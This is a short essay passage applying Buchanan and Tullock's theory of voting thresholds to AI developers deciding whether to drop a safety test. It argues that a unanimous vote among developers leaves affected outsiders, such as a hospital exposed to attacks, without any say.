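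Their theory doesn't automatically favour high thresholds, though. *The Rule of Unanimity* also counts a failure to act together as a cost if acting would have removed some harm. A group that can't agree to add a needed test leaves other people exposed to attacks, just as a group that votes to remove one does.

Buchanan and Tullock assumed that people choosing a rule don't know whether they will usually win or lose under it. They warned that their argument has little relevance where one side is clearly stronger and people can predict who will vote together. AI developers writing a specification know they will have to pay for the tests, and a hospital knows it may be attacked, so neither has much reason to choose a threshold as if it might later be in the other's position.

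A veto also protects only the people who have one. If all 30 voters were developers, a unanimous vote to drop the longer test would show that none of them expected to lose by it. If an attacker then used the model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital would have had no vote on the test, whether the threshold was 20 or 30.
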